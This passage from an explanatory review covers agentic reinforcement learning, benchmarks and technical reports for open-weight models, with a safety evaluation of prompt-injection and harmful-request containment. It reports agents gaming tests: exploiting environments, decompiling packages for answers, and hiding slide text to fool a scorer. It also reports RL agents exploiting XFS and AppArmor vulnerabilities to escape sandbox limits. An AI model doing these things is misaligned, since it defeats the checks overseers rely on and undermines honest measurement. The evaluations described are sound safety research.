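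Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, has a similar effect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without explicit reasoning, 63.3% at high effort and 67.9% at maximum effort. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 53.5% on BrowseComp at high effort and 73.2% at maximum effort. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 added 8.2 points on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but took about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Most of the gain came before the highest settings, so two models with similar scores may use very different numbers of tokens.

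How the harness managed context made little difference to Kimi K3's score on BrowseComp. The model scored 91.2% when the harness summarised the history at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% with a million-token window and no summaries. Kimi K2.5 had gained more than 14 points on the same benchmark when its harness discarded old history. A million-token window probably leaves less to gain from managing the context. Using several agents still helps. R&D World lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% with one agent and 93.3% with several.

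### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Some benchmark tasks have broken environments or incorrect tests. *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges such problems in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.9% on the original tasks and about 72.0% on a verified subset. The four-point difference may overstate the effect of faulty tasks, since the excluded tasks could also have been harder.

Changes to a benchmark can make old and new scores impossible to compare. On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, Moonshot reported 30.8% for Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek later reported 46.7%. For GLM-5.2, Moonshot reported 12.9% and the K2 Team later reported 26.2%. The two later reports specify version 1.0.6 of the public tasks, while Moonshot gives no version. A revision of the benchmark most likely explains the higher scores, because both models gained a similar amount.

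A model's name can also cover more than one version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 87.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 a few months later. Repaired tasks probably explain only part of the increase. The earlier report described a preview model, and the later scores are also higher on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions had not changed.

Solutions can leak into training data, or the agent can find them during the test. In the K2 Team's audit, described earlier, about three points of its largest model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score came from passes that exploited the environment. Blocking internet access prevents the agent from downloading answers, but can also break tasks that need it, as Amazon found with SWE-bench Verified.

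The K2 Team ran SWE-bench Pro in a strict mode, in which the agent had network access only to the model. Environment set-up and the verifier kept their internet access, so the tests could still download what they needed. GLM-5.2 scored 46.7% in this mode. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 58.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.1, under different test conditions. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at repairing software, so the conditions probably explain much of the gap. But the harness may also have differed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of internet access alone.

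DeepSeek also removes the repository's history and clears leftover packages and build files before its coding tests. Blocking these known sources of leaked answers reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because its agents still looked for other shortcuts. In CyberGym, a security benchmark, they decompiled Ubuntu system packages to find the vulnerabilities.

### Private benchmarks

A developer can avoid leaked answers by writing new tasks and keeping them private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen old vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score on this version as 39.0%. The 61-point drop shows that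 the perfect score was a poor guide to performance on new cases, but it does not measure contamination precisely because the new vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit.

Private tests can also be closer to what a company's users need. For *DeepSeek-V4*, more than 50 DeepSeek engineers contributed about 200 tasks from their own work, including new features, bug fixes and refactoring. After quality checks, 30 tasks remained. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 67% of these and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70%, a difference of one task.

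The main objection to a developer's internal benchmark is that outsiders can't check the tasks, the scoring or the conditions under which competing models were run. A developer might unintentionally choose tasks that suit its own model, especially if the same people also decide what to train on. On Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, its Kimi K3 scores 72.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 64.8%, but on the public DeepSWE benchmark GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 73.0% to 67.5%. This reversal could come from real differences between the tasks or from a selection that favours Kimi K3. Moonshot published a higher internal score for Claude Fable 5, at 76.9%, so the benchmark does not simply put Moonshot's own model first.

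A private benchmark is often the best evidence a developer has of whether its next model is better than its last. It is much weaker evidence for a public claim that the model beats a competitor's. An independent tester with unpublished tasks could avoid both leaked answers and the developer's conflict of interest, but the developer would have to trust the tester's choices.

### Whether agents carry out harmful tasks

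The tests above measure whether an agent can do what someone asks. *K2-Horizon* also includes a test of whether it will do things it shouldn't. The K2 Team assembled 311 tasks from five existing safety benchmarks, covering browsers, code, files and general tool use:

- 194 tasks in which the user directly asks for something harmful.
- 40 indirect prompt injections, in which the user's request is harmless but a web page, file or tool result contains hostile instructions.
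- 20 conversations that move towards harm over several turns.
- 57 harmless tasks, which show whether the agent is still useful.

The team ran its largest model alongside GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same harness, OpenCode, with one attempt per task. Each attempt ran in a fresh sandbox that could reach only the model. GPT-4o judged the full trajectories, except for the multi-turn conversations, which people reviewed. The judge rated harm from 0, for no harmful help, to 3, for substantial or complete help. The team counts an attempt as contained if it scores 0 or 1, meaning it gave no usable help towards the harmful goal.

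| | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests contained | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Prompt injections contained | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Multi-turn escalations contained | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| All harmful tasks contained | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| All harmful tasks fully refused | 46.9% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
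| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four but completed the fewest harmless tasks. K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed by only one harmful task in 254. The K2 Team warns against ranking the models by the multi-turn results, which depended little on the model being tested.

For prompt injections, containment is a better measure than refusal, because the ideal agent would complete the user's harmless request and ignore the hostile instructions. K2-Horizon fully refused only one of the 40 tasks, but the more serious result is that it gave usable help towards the attacker's goal in 25 of the 40 attempts.

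K2-Horizon refused harmful requests more reliably in chat than as an agent. In a separate chat evaluation without tools, it scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing them. As an agent, it refused 84.3% of direct requests in the general category, but only 30.0% of those for malicious file operations, where GLM-5.2 refused 85.0%. It refused 23.1% of requests to run malicious code, and the other models refused a similarly low share. The K2 Team concludes that the model responds more to the vocabulary of an attack than to what an action would do and whether anyone has authorised it.

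A model can also have a low rate of harm because it lacks skill. The K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model contained 59.1% of the harmful tasks, slightly more than the largest model did, but completed only 66.7% of the harmless ones. It probably contained some of the harmful tasks only because it failed to carry out the attack.

These rates are probably optimistic, because the test used fixed attacks and a real attacker could adapt to the model's responses. The K2 Team recommends that a person approve consequential actions and that operators restrict the agent's access to files and code execution. It says the results do not support unattended use of any model in the family, particularly with untrusted content.

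## What reinforcement learning adds and what transfers to new tools

An agent that solves more tasks after RL may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally. A score from one attempt per task can't distinguish these cases. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, helps distinguish them because a model that rarely solves a task will still solve it given enough attempts.

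### The argument from many attempts

In 2025 Yue and colleagues used pass@k to argue that RL mostly adds reliability. On single-turn reasoning problems, RL mainly raised the probability of solutions that the base model (the model before RL) could already reach, so the base model caught up when it had many attempts (summarised in Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*).

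Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After RL, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 70 problems and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average score from 5% to 63%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all 100 problems, while the trained model solves only 70. RL would make this model far more useful but narrow the range of problems it can solve.

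Researchers dispute this conclusion even for single-turn reasoning. Zhu and colleagues cite one later study that found new abilities after longer RL, and another that attributed the gains to new combinations of existing skills.

### Agents that stay ahead

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with agents. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, mainly with GRPO, on four kinds of task. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees the unit-test results and revises it. In InterCode-SQL, it does the same with database queries. BFCL requires sequences of tool calls, and FrozenLake is a game in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes.

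The trained models still outperformed their base models with up to 128 attempts per task. The result also held with PPO and GiGPO in place of GRPO, with two models outside the Qwen3 family, and on Terminal-Bench.

The advantage depended on how many turns the agent could take, however. These are the pass@8 scores of Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO, with the full turn limit and with a quarter of it:

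| Task (full limit) | Quarter limit, before | Quarter limit, after | Full limit, before | Full limit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70 turns) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| BFCL (24) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse on all four. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but that can't explain the drop in DeepCoder-MT, where every turn is a complete submission and a perfect agent would need only one.

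To find out what had improved, Zhu and colleagues put the 4-billion-parameter base and trained models in identical situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. They scored the actions by their exact value in FrozenLake and by the share of unit tests each program passed in DeepCoder-MT. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of those in DeepCoder-MT.

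After a mistake, the result reversed, and the trained model chose better in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases. When both models continued from the same mistakes, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the base model, and 38.5% of the time in DeepCoder-MT, compared with 22.9%. The researchers had planted these mistakes by making a bad move or having a smaller model damage the code. But the pattern also appeared with 191 real failed tool calls on BFCL, where the trained model corrected 41.4% in its next action and the base model corrected 27.2%.

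The reward probably explains much of this. When the reward is for the final outcome, an agent loses no reward for a careless first program that it can fix within ten turns, so the reward does little to encourage getting the program right at once. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, draws a turn limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum for each group of attempts and states it in the prompt. With a quarter of the maximum turns, BudgetMix raised the GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B's score on DeepCoder-MT from 31.5% to 45.5%, slightly above the base model's score. With the full limit, it made almost no difference. A model that relies on correcting itself later is a poor choice for irreversible actions, such as payments, even if its benchmark score is high.

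### How far the two results conflict

The single-turn and multi-turn results can both be right, because small improvements compound over a long task. Suppose a task involves five errors and the agent gets one chance to recover from each. If the BFCL correction rates apply every time, the base model succeeds with probability $0.272^5 = 0.15\%$ and the trained model with probability $0.414^5 = 1.2\%$. With 128 attempts, their chances of at least one success are 17% and 79%. The trained model does much better on pass@128 even though the base model could have taken all the same actions.

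Zhu and colleagues propose a similar explanation. On Terminal-Bench, the trained model's actions were almost as plausible under the base model as the base model's own, with an average negative log-probability of 12.20 compared with 10.25. Over a whole successful attempt, however, the trained model assigned its own text a log-probability about 228 higher than the base model did. RL may therefore mainly improve how reliably a model combines plausible actions in sequence.

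The figure of 228 is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares the probability of one exact text, including the reasoning, and the base model might solve the same task in other words. The pass@k curves can also miss rare successes. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has only a 12% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. The researchers also sampled with a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 10% of the probability at each step. The base model could therefore never produce some actions to which it gave some probability, and RL could make them available just by raising their probability past the cut-off.

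The multi-turn study is good evidence that RL helps an agent achieve more within a realistic number of attempts, but it is not evidence that RL taught the agent individual actions it could not have produced before.

### Which data to scale

How much RL adds also depends on what the model practises on. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied three quantities separately, each over a 32-fold range:

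- $D_E$ is the number of distinct environments. Two environments are distinct if they differ in their tools, the structure of their data, the way calls change that data, or the interface to the verifier.
- $D_T$ is the number of distinct tasks.
- $D_\tau$ is the average number of attempts at each combination of task and environment.

They used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and trained them on maths with a Python tool, software repair, websites and apps. Their measure of loss is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on tasks kept out of training. The fitted law is

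$$L = L_\infty + A\,D_T^{-\alpha_T} + B\,D_E^{-\alpha_E} + C\,D_\tau^{-\alpha_\tau} + I.$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however much data there is. $A$, $B$ and $C$ set the size of each term, and $I$ covers interactions between the quantities. The exponents $\alpha$ determine how quickly each term shrinks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on maths, they were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments, tasks or attempts therefore shrinks the corresponding term by 25%, 16% or 7% respectively. The order was the same in all 21 settings, which also included two other model families, PPO and a search domain. He and colleagues claim only this order, not the exact values.

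The interaction term matters in practice. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement.

In this study by He and colleagues, a new environment can be either a new world, such as another code repository or app, or a new structure around the same world, such as a different test program or editing tool. New worlds helped more. With the number of software environments fixed at 64, moving from one repository with 64 structural variants to eight repositories with eight variants each raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%, using the same amount of computation. Across domains, the exponent was 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structures, about the same as for tasks. Changing only the content, such as the starting data, gave 0.07.

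Most environments and tasks for RL are now synthetic, so the study also estimated how much real data they replace. With $D_r$ real and $D_s$ synthetic items,

$$L = f\big(D_r + \kappa(r)\, D_s\big), \qquad r = D_s / D_r,$$

where $f$ is the fitted law for that quantity and $\kappa$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.71, for example, 100 real and 100 synthetic environments are worth 171 real ones. The collapse ratio is the value of $r$ at which success, after peaking, falls 5% below the level reached with real data alone.

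| What is synthetic | Method | Discount at $r = 1$ | Collapse ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | AWM | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Tasks | AutoPlay | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Attempts | SWiRL | 0.34 | 1.4 |

He and colleagues attribute the order to how much outside checking each kind of data receives. A program checks a synthetic environment every time it runs, whereas a model's own attempts reproduce its habits. The discount formula cannot produce the collapse by itself, because if the amount of real data stays fixed, a discount of zero or more makes synthetic data useless at worst. The collapse ratios are better read as separate measurements of when harm begins.

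He and colleagues fitted their allocation rule on smaller runs, then used it to plan a run of the 14-billion-parameter model with four times the computation of the largest of those runs. They predicted 51.7% success and measured 51.3%. Using nearly the whole budget for extra attempts instead gave 42.9%.

The choice between adding environments and adding tasks can depend on price. A synthetic environment cost $4.10 and a synthetic task $0.18, so when an environment is only a structural variant of an existing world, tasks are usually a better use of the money. The evidence on new worlds is limited because the study never used more than 11 repositories. It also doesn't show that the exponents hold for models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

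### SFT with and without RL

The simplest way to measure RL's contribution is to test the same model after SFT and again after RL. In two comparisons described earlier, RL raised the score of Golubev and colleagues' repair agent from about 20% to 39%, and the average score of Raoof and colleagues' Qwen3-8B from 15.1% to 21.7%.

OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent-8B-RL*, the model card for an agent from the project behind the second result, shows how small an RL stage can be. SFT used 9,437 trajectories, and RL then ran for 45 steps with a batch size of 64 and eight attempts per task. If the batch size counts tasks, the model trained on at most 2,880 of the 5,000 available tasks, in about 23,000 attempts. OpenThoughts has published no benchmark scores for this checkpoint, so Raoof and colleagues' averages are the best guide to what RL added.

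*K2-Horizon* reverses the order, applying RL and merging before SFT. Its largest model gained more on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from SFT than from RL, and only SFT removed the loops of interrupt commands described earlier.

RL did reduce exact repetition inside those loops. After mid-training, 61.8% of consecutive turns inside a loop repeated the previous commands exactly, and the model sometimes repeated whole blocks of reasoning word for word. After RL, 0.3% of those turns were exact repeats. The model now tried different commands, but it still had not learned that waiting is usually enough when a terminal is slow.

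The share of the model's repeated commands that were waits rose from under 5% before RL to about half after it. From mid-training to the finished model, the average attempt shortened from 43.6 turns to 24.9, and a larger share of file operations were reads rather than writes. In this case, RL made the model more flexible when it was stuck, and the SFT demonstrations made waiting its normal response.

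*K2-Horizon* also includes two models that went from mid-training to SFT with no RL. They have 32 and 36 billion parameters and score 62.6% and 58.6% on the same benchmark, so RL is not necessary for a capable terminal agent. However, both models learned from trajectories from stronger teachers.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes the opposite approach. Its RL started from a mid-trained model that had seen no reasoning traces, and the developers used no demonstrations from other companies' models. They report steady improvement over thousands of steps, measured in the agentic run by the single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified. They describe the growth as log-linear, which means that each equal gain requires multiplying the total training by the same factor. Because the score measures single-attempt success, it does not show whether the range of tasks the model could solve grew.

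This RL also involved some SFT. When a run failed or a better base model became available, the developers fine-tuned a mid-trained model on about a million of the RL model's attempts and continued from there. Attempts from several late checkpoints worked better than attempts from the last one alone. For a fixed number of tokens, more distinct prompts helped more than extra attempts at the same ones, which matches the order He and colleagues found.

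In November 2026 the company RadixArk released a model made by training an existing one further with only RL. Le Fil IA's *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres* (2026) reports that the company used no SFT or distillation. According to RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026), training used 1,200 selected tasks, some with sessions of up to a million tokens, and took 18 days on 144 GPUs, or about 62,000 GPU-hours.

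| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | DaisyRose-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 75.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 42.2 | 46.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| IFBench | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| HLE, text only | 33.9 | 34.3 |

The score on the hardest benchmark more than doubled, which is the most convincing result in the table. The smaller gains are less certain. Le Fil IA notes that the published scores are the better of two runs in different number formats, which favours DaisyRose unless RadixArk treated the original model the same way. Using a different set-up, the K2 Team measured the original Qwen3.8-27B at 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is higher than DaisyRose's score, and at 90.5% on GPQA Diamond, which is almost equal to DaisyRose's.

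RL alone also started from a stronger model here than it did for Raoof and colleagues, whose Qwen3-8B gained less than a point from RL without SFT. Qwen3.8-27B was already a strong agent, so it produced many successful attempts for RL to reinforce.

### Transfer to unseen tools and harnesses

A strong test of transfer needs tools, environments or a harness that training did not include. New tasks in a familiar environment are a weaker test, and the difference is easy to miss in a table of scores.

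The study by He and colleagues measures transfer to new code and new apps, but not to new websites. Its software agents trained on 11 repositories, none of which appears in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used to test them. Its app agents were tested on tasks that each needed at least one app absent from training. Its web agents trained and were tested on the same five sites, so their improvement shows only that they could handle new requests on sites they knew. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' FrozenLake agents were tested on new maps but with no new actions.

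For the BFCL tests, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in tool environments from a separate collection, EnvFactory. The model's 7.2-point gain at the full turn limit is therefore evidence that what it learned transfers to other tools, to the extent that the two collections differ.

*K2-Horizon* provides a harder test of transfer because its RL included no tasks related to Terminal-Bench, and neither mid-training nor RL included trajectories from Terminus 2, the benchmark's harness. The pass rate still rose by 8.3 points after RL and merging, so some of what the specialists learned on other tasks was useful in an unfamiliar harness.

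The model's ability to format commands did not transfer to Terminus 2, which expects a JSON object with the next commands. The model became better at the tasks during RL, but its formatting got worse, and rejections rose from 1.49 to 3.26 per attempt. The K2 Team attributes this to RL never rewarding that format. SFT on Terminus 2 trajectories almost eliminated the problem, but by then the model had trained on the harness, so the final score of 70.2% is weak evidence of how it would do in a new one.

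Other claims about transfer have less evidence. Microsoft AI reports that adding maths, science and competitive-programming problems to agentic RL improved software repair and tool use, while agentic tasks neither helped nor harmed single-turn reasoning, but it gives no figures for either effect. It also says that practising with more than 50 tools in one environment improves generalisation, but offers this as a reason for the design, not as the result of a test with unseen tools. RadixArk trained on agent tasks and reports gains in science questions and instruction following. These would be transfer to other domains, but they are small enough for differences between test runs to matter.

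Researchers who looked for failures of transfer have also found them. The larger Agent-World model improved greatly on database tasks but not at all on GitHub tasks, and Wu and colleagues' travel planner got worse at answering questions with a search tool. OpenThoughts warns that its agent, whose RL all took place in Terminus 2 on one family of programming tasks, may generalise unevenly to other domains.

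## What open-weight reports disclose and what they leave out

To explain why an open-weight agent works well or badly, outsiders need to know which tasks it was trained on and which behaviour was rewarded. They depend mostly on the developer's technical report for this information.

The table compares five such reports. "Released" means outsiders can download the item or the code that produces it. "Numbers" means the developer gives the main quantities, and "words" means the developer describes the item without them. A formula with no values for its constants counts as words.

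| | *DeepSeek-V4* | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | *GLM-5* | *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | *K2-Horizon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration data | Words | Words | Words | Words | Numbers; code released |
| Teachers | Count only | Count only | Some named | Words | Some named |
| Environments and tasks | Words | Words | Numbers | Words | Numbers; code released |
| Rewards | Words | Words | Words | Words | Numbers |
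| RL settings | Words | Words | Numbers for reasoning, words for agents | Words | Numbers; code released |
| Evaluation harness | Numbers | Released | Numbers | Numbers | Released |

The bottom row has the most detail, far more than the rows about training data. Developers describe the harness, the step limit and the sampling settings because they want others to be able to run their models and get the advertised scores.

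### Pre-training in numbers, agent training in words

*DeepSeek-V4* gives more detail about pre-training than about RL or agentic data. For the smaller model, it reports the number of layers (43), the peak learning rate in pre-training (2.7 × 10⁻⁴), the largest batch size (75.5 million tokens) and the sequence length at each stage. For the RL that trained the specialists, it names GRPO and describes the settings as "closely aligned with our prior research". A reader can look up the earlier papers but cannot tell which settings changed. On agentic data in mid-training, it says only that DeepSeek added some to improve coding.

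*GLM-5* gives more detail about mid-training. The three stages used 1 trillion, 500 billion and 50 billion tokens, and the software data included about 10 million pairs of GitHub issues and pull requests. The paper reports that the share of synthetic agent trajectories increased in the later stages, but not what the share was. That number could matter a great deal, since most of the mid-training gain in Singhal and colleagues' smaller run depended on such trajectories.

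For reasoning RL, the same report gives the group size (32), the batch size (32) and both clipping limits (0.2 and 0.28). For agent RL, it shows the clipping limits only as symbols, without values, as it does with the staleness threshold discussed earlier.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives an example setting for its scheduler but no values for its reward weights. The reward for each step is a weighted sum of task performance, speed and good behaviour along the way, with the weights written only as $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The scheduler lets the trainer take finished attempts only from a window at the front of the queue, and in the example the window is 30% of the queue's length. With 1,000 attempts in the queue, a quick attempt in position 400 has to wait until the window reaches it, which keeps short attempts from dominating the early batches.

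A formula without its constants can describe very different training runs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives this penalty for long reasoning:

$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0 \exp\left(-\frac{b-b_{\min}}{\lambda\,\overline{\Delta b}}\right).$$

- $b$ is the effort level in the prompt, from 1 to 100, and $b_{\min}$ is the lowest level used in training.
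- $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length.
- $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible penalty.
- $k_0$ sets the overall strength of the penalty.
- $\overline{\Delta b}$ is the average gap between the effort levels used in training, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the penalty shrinks as effort rises.

DeepSeek does not publish the constants or the training levels. Suppose the levels were 25, 50, 75 and 100, so the average gap is 25. If $\lambda = 1$, the penalty per reasoning token is $e^3$, or about 20, times as large at the lowest level as at the highest. If $\lambda = 3$, it is $e$, or about 2.7, times as large. A model trained with $\lambda = 1$ would probably learn to reason far less at low effort, while one trained with $\lambda = 3$ might barely distinguish the levels. DeepSeek does give users the numbers they need, stating that the low, high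 and max settings of its paid service correspond to levels 50, 75 and 100.

### The tasks behind the gains

DeepSeek describes the post-training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as ordinary, with no new algorithm. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to data and environments that are larger, more varied and easier to check.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains how DeepSeek built this collection. Coding tasks start from sessions in which employees and outside partners used coding agents, or from public GitHub repositories with enough stars. One agent checks that a project runs in a container, picks a starting point and decides what the tests should cover. A second builds the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their trajectories to look for factual errors, unfair tests and loopholes. A repair agent fixes what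 the inspector finds, and the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek also used RL to train the model to write tasks, with rewards for difficulty and correctness.

For office work, DeepSeek collected data volunteered by employees and partners, then built imitations of the tools they used. It also turned reported failures of the model into new training environments.

Another developer could use this account to build a similar pipeline but not the same collection of tasks, because DeepSeek does not give the number of tasks, the minimum number of stars for a repository, or the mix of coding and office work. Cut-offs like the star minimum can change a collection greatly. For example, the Agent-World filter removed many hard but valid tasks.

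Outsiders also cannot check DeepSeek's explanation for the gains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 74.2% on DeepSWE, up from 54.4% for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the newer model is also about twice as large and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Isolating the effect of the tasks would require training the new base model on the old tasks, and DeepSeek does not report doing this. The reported curves show scores rising as RL continues, which is evidence that more RL on these tasks helped but does not show that these tasks were better than others.

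The GLM-5 Team reports more numbers. It built more than 10,000 software environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages, along with thousands of terminal tasks. For search questions, it collected over two million web pages and linked the people, places and facts in them. It then removed every question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. That rule is specific enough for another team to apply, although the results would depend on which model did the filtering.

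MiniMax describes at length how it builds its training tasks, but not the scale. Its software tasks cover more than ten programming languages, and its terminal tasks start from posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The company calls the software collection large but doesn't give its size. It also says it prefers terminal tasks with low pass rates, but not how low.

### Which failures developers report

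All four reports from commercial developers describe some failed experiments. *DeepSeek-V4* describes sudden jumps in the loss during pre-training and two remedies, though DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why they work. DeepSeek's later report describes two failed ways of starting new attempts during asynchronous RL. When it added a whole batch at a time, the training metrics oscillated. When it waited for every attempt at one task to finish before starting the next task, slow attempts held up the system.

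*The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that MiniMax kept full attention after testing sliding-window attention, which saves computation by limiting some layers to nearby tokens. MiniMax continued pre-training several sliding-window variants for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. With sliding-window attention, the score on one long-context retrieval test fell from 90 to 72. After SFT, the score on the telecom part of τ²-bench fell from 32.5 to 21.0, though the score on the retail part rose from 62.3 to 67.5.

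The GLM-5 report describes a similar failure with a smaller model. Alternating full-attention and sliding-window layers lowered its score on a 128,000-token test from 75.3 to 44.9, even after training on another 190 billion tokens.

These failures all concern architecture or infrastructure. The same developers report far less about which demonstrations or tasks made a model worse. One exception is slide design, where the GLM-5 Team's model learned to hide overlong text by cutting it off and to manipulate the spacing. In response, the team changed the program that renders and scores the slides.

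Groups that release data or the tools to make it report data failures more often. The K2 Team described how a folder name in its training data misled its model, and Raoof and colleagues published results even for their worst sources of tasks. Data failures may be more useful to publish than training crashes, which are hard to miss, because other developers can repeat a data mistake without noticing it.

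A plausible reason for the difference is that a rejected architecture has little commercial value, while a list of failed data experiments would reveal much of what went into the successful mixture.

### Who the teachers were

In on-policy distillation, the teachers are usually the developer's own specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports more than ten teachers, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports over 40. DeepSeek does not list the teachers, but it explains that the best one for a domain may come from a different stage of its model development, which suggests that they are its own models.

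The other kind of teacher writes the demonstrations for SFT. DeepSeek trained its specialists on "high-quality, domain-specific data" before RL, but its report does not identify who or what wrote that data. MiniMax attributes its search and office trajectories to "a rotating set of strong teacher models" but does not name them.

For RL, the GLM-5 Team kept maths and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models" could. *GLM-5* gives GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as examples of these teachers. The filter needs only a record of which problems they solved. The passage describing it does not show whether their written answers also became training data, although the word "teacher" might suggest it.

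The names of the teacher models matter for research because the choice of teacher greatly affected the student's scores in experiments by Raoof and colleagues. If a developer withholds those names, researchers can't account for one of the larger known influences on the result.

The names also matter in a political dispute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation here means training on another model's outputs. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

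*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports disagreement over how much distillation has helped Chinese models. An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason they had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

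The technical reports do not contain enough information to settle this. When a report does not name the teacher, it could be a closed American model, an open-weight model or the developer's own earlier model, and the omission is not evidence for any of the three. Even when the teachers are in-house specialists, they may first have been trained on another company's outputs.

A model's behaviour also doesn't reliably show where its training data came from. A model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT, as some of the K2 Team's teacher models did, might have learned to do so directly from a closed model, from an open-weight model that had learned it earlier, or from conversations posted on the web. Stronger evidence would come from the American companies' records of who sent requests to their models, or the Chinese developers' records of the source of each demonstration.

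### Computation and safety tests

DeepSeek plots the scores of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash against the number of RL steps but does not report the total GPU-hours. The GLM-5 Team also omits this total from its account of agentic RL. Without these totals, an outsider cannot tell whether one developer's method is better than another's or was simply run for longer.

The K2 Team publishes the duration of each stage, measured from its logs. *K2-Horizon* states that these figures exclude data preparation, ablations and time spent waiting for machines. When several specialists trained in parallel, the RL figure counts only the longest chain of runs. The 4.7 days of RL for the largest model are therefore the elapsed time for a team that already knows which settings work. Finding those settings took further computation, and another group with a different base model would probably have to repeat some of that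 work.

Neither DeepSeek report includes safety tests. This omission matters more for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because the model is capable at computer security. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports scores of 88.1% on CyberGym and 15.3% on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. DeepSeek calls this the best result among open models on security tasks. It asks the community to use these abilities responsibly, but reports no tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

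The same report's description of its sandboxes does contain evidence of risky behaviour. During RL, agents exploited recently disclosed vulnerabilities in two parts of Linux, the XFS file system and the AppArmor security software. They also obtained answers through a service that supplies software packages. DeepSeek tightened the sandboxes' restrictions in response. It does not report how often agents did these things or whether the finished model would do them on a user's computer. A short test of the finished model in a sandbox with the old restrictions could have answered the second question.

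The K2 Team published both a chat evaluation and the agentic evaluation described earlier, and the results were unflattering to its model. A reader who only counts alarming findings would therefore think worse of K2-Horizon than of models whose developers published no such test.

### Reasons to withhold

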